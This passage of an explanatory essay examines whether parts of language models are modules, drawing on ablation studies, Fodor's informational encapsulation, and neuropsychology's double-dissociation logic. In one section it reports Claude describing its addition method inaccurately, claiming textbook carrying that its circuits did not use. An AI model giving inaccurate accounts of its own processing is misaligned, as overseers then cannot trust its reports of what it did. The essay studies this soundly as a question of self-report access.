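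This answers the objection that the method finds outliers regardless of the contrast. AlKhamissi and colleagues' language network could still contain outliers, though, because sentences differ from non-words far more than a grammatical sentence differs from its ungrammatical version, and an outlier could respond to that larger difference. The evidence so far clearly shows that the models depend on the selected units, but it is uncertain how much of that dependence is specific to language.

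The measure used to select units can also change whether they appear dedicated to a subject. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient to find neurons that matter more for Chinese than for English, or the reverse. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but in 12 of them, ablating the English neurons did not detectably hurt English more than Chinese. This asymmetry reversed when the paper used a different measure of importance.

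They also added the two preferences together, and the total was positive in every model. One dedicated set of neurons can make the total positive by itself, so this result doesn't show that both sets are dedicated. If ablating the Chinese neurons raises the error on Chinese by 3 points more than on English, and ablating the English neurons raises both errors equally, the total is 3 + 0 = 3.

### Units for grammatical agreement

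Kryvosheieva and colleagues mainly asked whether different grammatical rules depend on the same units. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and found the top 1% of units separately for each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP. To test whether the models need these units, the researchers selected them using half of the sentence pairs, then ablated them and measured accuracy on the other half. Ablating these units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units.

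The fall varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but averaged only 3.9 in the other five. In DeepSeek it was 0.76, which is less than the average effect of random ablation across the seven models. The localizer found consistent units in all the models, so this is a clear case of selectivity with little sign of necessity.

Two randomly chosen sets of units would share about 1% of their members, but different tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") shared 69% on average. The figure was 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and the words they refer to. Units for each of these three kinds of agreement also overlapped by 15% to 23% with units for the other two, compared with 6% to 8% for grammar that does not involve agreement. Different tests of quantifiers such as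 "every" and "most" shared only about 2%. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

Agreement therefore looks like a real category within these models, while "grammar" does not. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested Gemma in Russian and Chinese, where the pattern largely held. Gemma's agreement units for English overlapped by 10% with those for Russian and by 2% with those for Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

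The localizer compares complete sentences, one of which contains an error, so it may find units that respond to a mistake after it appears rather than units that help the model choose the right verb. Some of the units may also respond to any surprising word. When the researchers swapped nouns or verbs in a way that changed the meaning but kept the grammar intact, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. That is only slightly below the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement, and above the overlap between agreement and other kinds of grammar.

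The ablations also do not show whether the models need these units only for agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the units for each phenomenon and measured performance on that phenomenon. They did not report whether ablating the shared agreement units impairs only agreement, and they say further interventions are needed to establish how much those units matter.

### Who draws the boundaries

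Every test of domain specificity starts with a list of domains, and in work on language models that list usually comes from the study of people. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) defines formal linguistic competence, roughly the ability to produce well-formed language, as the computations that the human language network carries out. BLiMP's 12 categories come from a linguistic theory. A transformer need not divide up its work according to either list, and BLiMP's categories match its divisions only in part, since the agreement categories correspond to groupings in the model but the quantifier category does not.

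An experiment that borrows the wrong category can make a specialised part look unspecialised. For example, a head might do nothing but find items earlier in the text that still need a match. It would help with subject-verb agreement, closing brackets in computer code and closing quotation marks in a novel. Tests on grammar, code and fiction would each show that the model needs the head, and a researcher comparing the three would conclude that the head is general-purpose. But it does one narrow job, for which the researcher had no category. A researcher who tested only agreement and arithmetic would make the opposite mistake and call the same head a grammar module. The dispute about the face area is similar, because if Gauthier is right, "faces" is the wrong name for what the area does.

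The same difficulty arises with categories drawn from brain damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used transcripts from people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain injury or disease, to look for corresponding functions in language models. It isolated circuits for separate functions such as grammatical fluency, but the types of aphasia that neurologists distinguish in patients were highly entangled in the models.

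One remedy is to measure which tasks share neurons and group them accordingly. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with 46 tasks, and the groups closely matched the four domains they had taken from neuroscience: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. This is the best evidence so far that the borrowed boundaries are at least roughly right. But they had picked the tasks to represent those four domains, so the method could not have revealed a fifth domain with no counterpart among human brain networks, and a head that matches up partners would not have fit any of the groups.

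## Informational encapsulation: what a part of a network can and cannot use

A system is informationally encapsulated to the extent that, while it works, it can use only its input and the information it stores itself. Fodor's example is a parser, which works out the grammar of a sentence as a person hears it. The parser can use the sounds and its own store of grammar, but not the listener's beliefs about what the speaker is likely to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that information a system looks up along the way does not count as its input. Otherwise every system would be encapsulated, because anything it consulted would count as input.

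Domain specificity limits the questions a system answers, whereas encapsulation limits the information it can use to answer them. A detective who investigates only murders has a narrow domain but is not encapsulated, because solving a case may depend on a train timetable or the chemistry of paint. A program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises accepts arguments about any subject but uses only the premises and the rules of logic, so it will approve a valid argument for an absurd conclusion.

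Comparing activity or damage across tasks therefore cannot show that part of a network is encapsulated. Han and colleagues found neurons that matter mainly to one kind of task, but did not test what information those neurons use. They leave it to later work to trace how a language system might pass information to a reasoning system.

### Illusions and beliefs

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but the arrowheads at their ends make one look longer. Someone who measures the lines will believe they are equal, but they will still look unequal. The visual system apparently cannot use that belief, although it is true and directly relevant. Fodor consistently cited this illusion as a main piece of evidence for encapsulation (McCauley and Henrich, 2006, *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*).

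Western adults are more susceptible to the illusion than most other people, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune. McCauley and Henrich conclude that years of experience can change how people see the lines, but accept that this doesn't show that a belief can change it immediately. The same distinction applies to neural networks. Training adjusts every part of a network to all the training data, so every part reflects outside information in the long run. Encapsulation concerns what a part can use during a single run, when the weights are fixed.

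Fodor argued that belief formation is not modular, because the systems that form beliefs cannot be encapsulated. Anything a person knows may bear on what else they should believe, or as he wrote, "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy". How well a belief is supported also depends on features of the whole set of beliefs, such as its simplicity. An encapsulated system could consult only its own store of information, so it would miss both kinds of support.

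This argument concerns the information a system can consult, which may be more than it does consult. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a system can have unlimited access to a database without searching all of it. So if part of a network doesn't use some information in any of our tests, we have evidence that it never does, but not yet evidence that it can't.

### Influences on the input and on the processing

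The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced a related concept, cognitive penetrability. Perception is cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs or desires directly affect its processing in a way that makes sense given the content of those beliefs or desires. A system that is impenetrable in this sense may still not be encapsulated. When people watch a mouth say "ga" while the sound "ba" plays, they hear "da". Speech perception therefore uses visual information, even if beliefs don't affect it. Fodor's defenders can reply that speech perception is a single system that takes both sound and sight as input.

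Many psychologists have reported that beliefs and desires change what people see, for example that desirable objects look closer. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 such papers since 1995 and argued that none provides compelling evidence. One of their objections is that a belief or desire may change only the input to vision. If I close my eyes because I want darkness, my desire changes what I see, but only by blocking the light, so this isn't evidence that desires affect visual processing.

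Attention can act in the same way. People can deliberately switch between the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing in which either of two faces can appear to be in front. The philosopher Paul Churchland took this as evidence that thought controls vision. Later studies found that the switch depends on which corner of the cube people attend to, and attending to a corner has the same effect whatever their reason for doing so. Similarly, golfers who putt well judge the hole to be larger, but the effect disappeared when experimenters hid the hole at the moment of the stroke. Firestone and Scholl recommend varying the belief or intention while holding attention constant, or the reverse.

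Their conclusion remains controversial. Supporters of predictive processing, such as the philosopher Andy Clark, hold that the brain constantly uses what it has learned to predict incoming signals, which would leave little room for encapsulation. Evidence from hearing also challenges their conclusion. If a cough replaces the first sound of "_eel", people hear "wheel" when the sentence ends with "axle" and "peel" when it ends with "orange". Firestone and Scholl themselves allow that attention sometimes shapes the content of perception rather than only selecting a location. But even reviewers who believe in cognitive penetration agree that a convincing case must not work merely through attention.

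### What a transformer's wiring allows

The components of a transformer share the residual stream, so the wiring puts very few limits on what information each can use. The main limit is depth. A head in layer 3 can read other positions only as they stand at layer 3, so it cannot use anything that later layers compute. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that a head may therefore have to recompute something that an earlier position computes only in a later layer. In Han and colleagues' models, some language neurons lie in early layers, while the neurons for reasoning are concentrated in middle and late ones, so the early language neurons cannot use the results of that reasoning in the same pass. They can use them in later passes if the model writes out its reasoning, because each token it produces enters the first layer as new input.

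Apart from this, a component can be encapsulated only if it has learned to be insensitive to information it can access. Suppose the stream holds only three numbers, (3, 1, 0), and a neuron weights them by (1, 2, 0). Its weighted sum is 3 + 2 = 5. If another component adds 4 to the third number, the sum is still 5, because the neuron has access to that number but gives it a weight of 0.

This insensitivity is unlikely to be perfect. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before a component uses it, so a large addition to the stream makes everything else in it slightly smaller. An attention head's weights also sum to 1, so any weight it gives to a new sentence reduces the weight on the rest of the text.

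A mixture of experts might seem to offer stricter separation, because its router sends each token to only a few experts. The output of such a layer is:

layer output = sum over the selected experts of (router weight × expert's output)

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the router and the selected experts all receive the same vector, representing everything in the stream at that position. Routing determines which experts process a token without limiting the information they receive from the stream. Whatever the unselected experts have stored in their weights is unavailable for processing the token at that layer, but the next layer makes a new selection.

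The restriction would matter more if each expert stored knowledge about one subject. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert with a single subject should have fallen into one cluster, and random features into about 17. The average was about 11 in both models tested. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes which tokens the router sends to an expert from which words the expert's output promotes, since "specialised" can refer to either. Routing determines the expert's input, so even an expert that received only chemistry tokens could use whatever else the stream contained to process them.

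In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) searched Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, for groups of experts dedicated to a language or skill. They chose six groups in advance and switched them off one at a time. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test. Switching it off raised the model's prediction error on Arabic by 1.80 nats per token, which makes the correct token about six times less likely. The largest rise on any other language was 0.43. This is good evidence that the group is dedicated to Arabic, but it doesn't bear on encapsulation, because the Arabic experts still receive everything in the stream.

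### How to test a part

To test for encapsulation, we hold the part's proper input fixed, change other information, and measure how much the part's output changes. We can compare this with the effect of changing the proper input:

leakage = (change in output when other information changes) / (change in output when the proper input changes)

In this made-up example, a group of neurons adds two numbers. Changing 36 + 59 to 36 + 58 changes the group's output by 8 units, while replacing the paragraph before the sum changes it by 0.4. The leakage is the second change divided by the first, 0.4 / 8 = 0.05, so the group is almost encapsulated with respect to that paragraph. Other kinds of information might affect it more.

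The disputes about perception suggest two precautions. First, we have to specify the proper input in advance, here the two numbers and the instruction to add them. Otherwise anything that affects the neurons could count as input. Second, we have to check whether a paragraph added to the prompt changes how earlier components represent 36 and 59. We can do this by patching the original representations of the numbers back in. If the paragraph then no longer affects the neurons, it was changing their input and not their processing, just as closing your eyes changes the input to vision and not how vision works.

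We should also measure the part's own output rather than the model's answer, because a part can do the same thing in two contexts and still affect the answer differently. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studied how the same change to a neuron's output affects a model's choice of number in different contexts. The direct effects were almost identical across contexts, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Once later layers had processed the change, the similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.78.

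Finally, the other information should be relevant. The Müller-Lyer illusion is good evidence because the viewer's belief would correct the error if vision could use it. Unrelated text might disturb a part even if the part doesn't use the text's content. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), irrelevant text changed the length of models' written reasoning on the same mathematics problems, but the reasoning mentioned the text only briefly, to dismiss it. A closer counterpart of the illusion would be to tell a model that 6 + 9 makes 16 in this problem and see whether its addition neurons still produce a 5.

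### The evidence so far

The evidence is thin, because no published study appears to have run this whole test on a part already identified as a module. The closest is *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which kept a question fixed and added irrelevant text before it. In its example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. This cuts the odds of "Berlin" against any word whose logit stays the same to about a third of what they were.

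At the position of a subject such as "Germany", MLPs add associated information to the stream. The added text left this contribution effectively unchanged, although the text came before the subject and attention could have brought in information from it. The problem arose at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. There, a few attention heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text. They then contributed less to the correct answer, mainly because they took less from the question. When Kukreja and colleagues prevented about ten heads per model from attending to the added text, they recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks.

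So recalling a fact is not encapsulated as a whole, but one stage of it might be. The effect also occurs largely through attention, so it is open to Firestone and Scholl's objection. Components that read what these heads write receive a different input, but may process it exactly as before. Whether the heads themselves are encapsulated depends on whether we count selecting which positions to attend to as part of their function. The experiments covered factual recall and tracking names, but not arithmetic.

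Logic can be used to test encapsulation, since a system for judging validity should ignore whether the conclusion is believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that both people and language models tend to call an argument valid if they find its conclusion believable. This shows that beliefs affect the answer, but it doesn't show at what point in the processing they do so.

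Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small early model. Using arguments made of letters, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", they found a circuit that helps the model answer C by suppressing B. They then replaced the letters with words, including false premises such as "All people are blond". The model still needed the circuit, but attention heads outside it that carry knowledge about the world also contributed. Kim and colleagues describe this as possible contamination of the circuit. However, those heads could bias the answer without changing what the circuit computes. To find out whether the circuit itself is affected, we would have to compare its own output on believable and unbelievable arguments.

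### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The most detailed account of an arithmetic circuit is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They trained a substitute for its MLPs made of features, which are units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how the features affect one another on a given prompt, then checked the main steps by intervening in the original model.

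The model computes 36 + 59 along two paths at once. In one path, which estimates the size of the answer, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which finds the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare the last-digit features to a lookup table, because the model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits. If "near 92" covers 88 to 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

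The last-digit path appears insensitive to the size of the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the feature for 6 and 9 responds to numbers with those endings. This is a small version of the encapsulation test, with the last digits as the proper input and the tens digits as the other information, but it covers only one short form of prompt.

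The same feature is also active outside ordinary sums. In a list of academic references, it helps predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature also helps complete a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

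The feature performs the same narrow function in each of these texts, but it is less clear whether it is encapsulated. The model's result depends on information about when the journal *Polymer* began. If other components first convert that information into "a number ending in 9", it affects only the feature's input. This is plausible because the feature appears in such different texts, but nobody has held the two digits fixed and measured whether the surrounding text changes the feature's output.

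The method is also poorly suited to finding leakage. It takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so it would miss the kind of intrusion that Kukreja and colleagues found. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from it for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and proposed that the models add by rotating it. The helix also affects subtraction, multiplication and division, so it is not specific to addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) shows where the proper input arrives, which we would need to know to test for encapsulation. Replacing the output of certain attention layers on 347 + 231 with their output on 261 + 512 made the model much more likely to answer 773,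 the second sum. Those layers therefore carry the numbers to the position where the model answers.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also computed the circuit for this longer conversation and found the same features active as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do addition.

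This resembles Fodor's limited central accessibility, which restricts the information that flows out of a system, whereas encapsulation restricts what flows in. People can understand a sentence without being able to report how they parsed it. Claude likewise gave the right sum but described its method incorrectly.

But later heads can read what the last-digit feature wrote to the stream, so the wiring does not make the steps inaccessible. The model may lack any component that turns this information into a description, or it may have one and still give the textbook answer because that answer is common in explanations of addition. One false report isn't enough to tell which is true. A better test would be to change an intermediate step, for example by swapping the last-digit feature, and ask the model again. If its description never changed when the method did, that would be much stronger evidence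 that whatever produces the description can't access the steps.

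## Dissociation: the inference from selective damage to separate parts

Researchers must identify a part before they can test whether it is domain-specific or encapsulated. Neuropsychologists often know only which tasks a patient can still do after an injury, and they try to infer from this what parts the mind has. Their main evidence is dissociation. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task I and spares task II, and another lesion does the reverse.

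### Why one dissociation is not enough

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955. He started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes might serve sight and not touch. But they might also serve both, with touch needing less of them. Teuber called this second possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization" (quoted in Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*).

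Teuber had in mind Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Rats that lost more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, had serious trouble with a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler one after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore show a single dissociation, although the same tissue served both mazes. Chater and Ganis (1991) give an everyday parallel in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*. Many people can walk but hardly run, because running demands more of the same body, and presumably nobody can run but not walk.

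A second lesion with the opposite effect counts against this explanation. If touch is harder to impair than sight, any damage that impairs touch should impair sight at least as badly. So if damage elsewhere in the brain impairs touch and spares sight, that difference alone can't explain both results. Teuber wrote that a double dissociation is "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a function is specific to a region. That claim was too strong, as we will see. Even if the two functions have separate locations, each location may also serve other functions. Teuber had no comparable evidence about hearing, for example, so the temporal lobes might have served hearing as well as sight.

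### Two patients with opposite memory problems

Later neuropsychologists dropped Teuber's requirement that the lesions be in different places, because they wanted to learn how the mind is organised rather than the brain. One of their first successes concerned memory. In the 1960s, most psychologists believed that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory.

Surgeons had removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM. He could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. This fitted the accepted model, because long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs, plus something else that HM had lost.

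Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem after a head injury. When given two digits, he could recall only the first, but he stored new material in long-term memory normally. Tim Shallice said this was theoretically impossible when his colleague Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to him. The case led psychologists towards a model with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken material.

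This argument relied mainly on KF, whose pattern contradicted the accepted model, while HM's was compatible with both models. A patient known as GR similarly challenged the dominant theory of reading, which held that readers must convert print to sound before they can understand it. He read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman", so he had grasped something of the meaning without working out the sound. A single patient can therefore be strong evidence against a theory that rules out what the patient does, but inferring a new set of parts from two patients takes more assumptions.

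### The argument in full

We can write the inference from a double dissociation to separate parts as follows:

1. The normal mind consists of components that work somewhat independently.
2. All people without brain damage have the same components, connected in the same way. This is universality.
3. Damage only removes or impairs components and does not make the rest reorganise. This is subtractivity.
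4. Damage can affect one component and spare another.
5. One patient is impaired on task II but not task I, and another is impaired on task I but not task II.
6. Therefore, task I depends on a component that task II doesn't need, and task II depends on a component that task I doesn't need.

The conclusion is modest, since the two tasks could still share all their other components. The first premise also assumes less than it may appear to. Caramazza and Coltheart (2006), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, note that some neuropsychologists believe in modules of Fodor's kind, while others assume only that the mind has components in Herbert Simon's sense. They add that this second assumption is enough to make progress.

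The fourth premise is that components with separate functions are also separate enough in the brain for an injury to damage one and spare the other. Two modules could instead be so intermingled in the tissue that any injury damages both, and then no patient would show the dissociation. Two impairments that usually occur together are also poor evidence that the tasks share a component, because the tasks may depend on separate components that are close together in the brain.

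In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), Glymour made such premises precise by treating the mind as a diagram of nodes and arrows. He assumed that a patient either has an ability or lacks it, and that every diagram we can make by deleting nodes and arrows from the normal one will eventually turn up in some patient. The second assumption is unrealistic for patients, but researchers can delete any combination of parts from a neural network. However, the 128 attention heads of pythia-1b alone allow 2^128 different deletions, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros, so researchers can test only a tiny, carefully chosen fraction.

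Glymour's other simplification, treating abilities as either present or absent, is a more serious problem. Real performance usually comes in degrees, and when it does, the conclusion no longer follows from the premises.

### Resource artefacts

A resource artefact is a dissociation that arises because two tasks react differently to damage in one shared system. "Resource" here means whatever the damage reduces, such as the number of working neurons. Suppose that a single system performs both tasks, and that two patients have these scores:

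| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 10% | 20% |

Damage to a single resource can produce opposite dissociations in two patients. For example, patient A might have lost 30% of the resource and patient B 80%. Performance on task II falls in proportion to the loss, so A scores 70% and B scores 20%. Task I tolerates a moderate loss and then collapses, so A scores 95% and B scores 10%. A is therefore better at task I by 25 points, and B is better at task II by 10 points. Bullinaria reports that simulated networks produce this weak kind of double dissociation rather easily.

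In 1988, Shallice proposed a stricter condition that compares the two patients on each task, rather than the two tasks within each patient. Patient A must do significantly better than patient B on one task and significantly worse on the other. If the patients also show opposite dissociations in the ordinary sense, they have a cross-over double dissociation. The patients in the table fail the stricter condition because A does better than B on both tasks, by 95% to 10% and by 70% to 20%.

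The condition rules out a single shared resource, as long as having more of that resource never makes performance worse. The patient with more of it would do at least as well as the other on both tasks, so each patient couldn't be better at a different task. Two patients with reading problems appear to meet the condition. KT could read every non-word but only 47% of irregular words such as "pint", which break the usual rules of pronunciation. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest non-words. This comparison assumes that WB read irregular words about as well as real words overall.

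Davies points out that a resource artefact is still possible when each patient scores in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Suppose the normal range starts at 90%, patient A scores 99% on task I and 89% on task II, and patient B scores 40% on task I and 91% on task II. Each patient is normal on a different task, but their scores on task II differ by only two points, which could easily be chance. If so, a single system could explain both patients' scores, since mild damage might lower performance on task II slightly and further damage might affect only task I.

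### When a cross-over rules out a single resource

Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence* that a cross-over rules out a single underlying process only on the assumption that performance on both tasks changes in the same direction as that process changes. For example, a camera whose exposure is stuck too low loses detail in dark scenes but copes with bright ones, while one whose exposure is stuck too high loses detail in bright scenes but copes with dark ones. The two cameras would show a cross-over even though they differ in only one setting.

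Damage may also improve a neural network's performance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (1998), Juola and Plunkett report that random damage to a small network sometimes improved its performance on a category of words. Language models also contain components that work against a task, such as the neurons in the agreement circuit that make the wrong verb more likely. Ablating those neurons could improve agreement while harming something else.

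Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which performance on two tasks moves in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Suppose a third patient, C, joins the two in the table and scores 60% on task I and 85% on task II. A does better than B on both tasks, but better than C only on task I. If both tasks depend on the same single resource, and performance on each consistently improves or consistently worsens as that resource grows, differences in the resource can't explain all three patients' scores. Changing the camera's setting couldn't produce this pattern either, because it always improves results for one kind of scene and worsens them for the other.

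A reversed association is therefore better evidence that more than one process exists, but it shows little about how the processes relate to the tasks. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which both processes serve both tasks and one process depends entirely on the other. Even a reversed association could be misleading, because performance on a task might peak at some middle level of a single resource.

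### What other explanations remain

Even if we find a clear cross-over and have good reason to think that damage never improves performance, two parts could still serve both tasks in different proportions. Say that the score on task I falls by 0.9 points for each 1% of part 1 that is lost and by 0.1 points for each 1% of part 2, while task II shows the reverse. A patient who has lost 60% of part 1 will score 100 − 54 = 46 on task I and 100 − 6 = 94 on task II. A patient who has lost 60% of part 2 will score 94 on task I and 46 on task II, so there is a large cross-over even though both tasks use both parts.

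Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives the example of two athletes with blisters. One has practised the javelin too much and can no longer throw it, but can still put the shot. The other has practised the shot too much and can no longer put it, but can still throw the javelin. Both events use the whole body, and especially the throwing hand, but they press on different parts of the skin. It would be badly wrong to infer that the two events use separate systems, although it would be correct to infer that something differs between them.

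The size of a dissociation also doesn't show how much of the system is separate. Suppose one person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. The body digests both foods in nearly the same way, and the difference lies in some small chemical details. But if we knew nothing about anatomy, we might conclude from the allergies that people have one digestive system for each food. Chater notes that a dissociation can be as extreme as we like even if the separate components are tiny.

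This example is compatible with the conclusion above, because each food involves something the other doesn't, but it shows how weak that conclusion is. An ablation that destroys a model's arithmetic and spares its grammar might damage a dedicated arithmetic system, or the last small step of a process otherwise shared with grammar. To tell these apart, researchers need to identify the components each task uses and count how many are shared.

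Another of Chater's examples casts doubt on even the modest conclusion. People normally write on a blackboard and pick fruit standing up, using their dominant hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the other one but can't write properly, while someone who injures their legs can write sitting on a chair but can't pick the fruit. This is a double dissociation between two tasks that normally use the same parts, and it arises entirely because people can work around the hand injury when picking fruit and the leg injury when writing.

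Backups of this kind don't violate subtractivity, because the other hand was there all along. They also cause problems for ablation. If a network can answer simple questions in two ways but hard questions in only one, ablating the usual route will impair only its answers to hard questions. The route will then seem dedicated to hard questions, even though the network normally uses it for both.

Finally, the system may not divide into discrete parts. Shallice's example is a pair of patients with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the reverse pattern. The cells that handle these two positions are in different places, but they belong to a continuous map of the visual field, so it would be odd to call them two modules. A network that represented numbers along a continuous scale could produce the same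 pattern. One ablation might spoil sums near 20 and another might spoil sums near 80, even if neither range had its own module.

Chater and Ganis add the example of an electronic circuit whose whole design is known. Different faults in it disrupted different tasks, even though no larger section of the circuit served only one task.

### Subtractivity and universality in a trained network

Subtractivity is the assumption that a damaged system is the normal one with something missing. In people, this is open to doubt because brains can change after an injury and patients can learn new ways to do a task. The assumption also applies only to a system that has finished learning. McClelland and Lupyan point out in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that damage before learning can change how the rest of the system develops.

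A trained network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so an ablation can't cause new learning. This makes subtractivity more plausible than it is for patients, but doesn't guarantee it. Later components can respond to an ablation during the same run and partly make up for the loss. Setting activations to zero can also disturb later components, so performance on a task may drop even if the ablated neuron carries no information about it.

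Components that work against a task are a different problem. Glymour left such inhibitory connections out of his diagrams, and observed that if they were included, an injury could give a patient an ability that normal people lack. We could then no longer infer what a part contributes from what the system can't do without it.

Universality matters because neuropsychologists can rarely avoid combining evidence from different people. As Caramazza and Coltheart explain, if a system has 10 components and 10 pathways between them, and damage can affect each one independently, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible patterns of damage. Two patients are unlikely to have the same pattern, so averaging over a group would mix different injuries. Researchers therefore study patients one at a time. They can combine the evidence from HM and KF only if the two men had the same memory system before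 their injuries.

Ablating two parts of the same network has an advantage over neuropsychology. It doesn't require this assumption, because the two damaged networks are copies of one system. But claims about language models in general do require it, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that ablating the units for difficult tasks had the expected effect on hard mathematics in only three of ten models.

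Even two networks with the same components can divide the work among those components differently. Davies describes a model of reading by David Plaut and colleagues with two routes from print to speech, one of which passes through the meaning of the word. In a simulation, Plaut changed two training settings, which changed how many irregular words the other route learned to read without help. The same damage to the route through meaning would then affect some readers much more than others. Plaut and colleagues used this to explain why some patients who have lost the meanings of words can still read irregular ones aloud. Coltheart objected that the explanation is circular, since nobody measured how those patients divided up the work before they were injured. With a neural network, we can measure the division of work before ablating anything.

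### Davies's reply to the sceptics

Because double dissociations can arise in many ways without separate modules, some researchers doubt the method altogether. Juola and Plunkett argued that double dissociations may be just the two tails of a bell curve. They damaged a single network at random, with equal severity each time, and some of the lesions happened to impair performance on one kind of word more than another. Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?*, objected that the search for dissociations assumes modularity. In their view, modular theories have no fixed criteria for a "pure case", so their supporters keep looking for purer patients and adding to the list of modules.

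Davies replies that neuropsychologists never relied on the inference these critics refuted. No evidence in any science logically guarantees the theory that explains it. A double dissociation supports separate modules if they are the best explanation of it, so other explanations remain possible and other evidence still matters. Davies thinks it is hard to find neuropsychologists who clearly claimed more than this. But the critics had some grounds for their objection, since Teuber wrote of "conclusive proof", and Shallice complained in 1988 that researchers had begun to treat the step to separate subsystems almost as a logical inference.

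Bayes' theorem shows how to weigh a double dissociation against everything else we know:

odds of two systems after the evidence = (probability of the evidence if there are two systems / probability if there is one) × odds before the evidence

Davies illustrates this with a simplified brain that has only two locations. He supposes that if one system performs both tasks, two patients will show a double dissociation with probability 0.001. If there are two systems, he supposes they are equally likely to be spread over the whole brain or to occupy one location each. If they are spread out, the probability is still 0.001. If they occupy one location each, it is 0.1 when the patients' injuries are in different places and zero when they are in the same place. These average to 0.05 if we don't know where the injuries are and both arrangements are equally likely. The probability given two systems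 is then (0.001 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.0255, so a double dissociation multiplies the odds of two systems by 25.5.

If scans show that the injuries are in different places, the probability rises to (0.001 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.0505, and the evidence multiplies the odds by 50.5. Teuber's original requirement about location therefore strengthens the inference. This gain depends on each system being in the same place in both patients, which is another form of universality. An ablation study meets this condition automatically, because the researcher knows exactly what was ablated and both ablations are in the same network.

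The numbers are invented, but they show why a strong dissociation may not settle a dispute. If other evidence had already made a single system 100 times more probable than two, multiplying the odds in favor of two systems by 25.5 would still leave a single system about four times more probable.

Davies also uses a later simulation by Plunkett and Bandelow to estimate how likely a single system is to produce a double dissociation. They damaged copies of one network in 13,720 random ways. By a strict standard, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one lesion did the reverse. The chance that two lesions picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720), or about 1.3 in a million.

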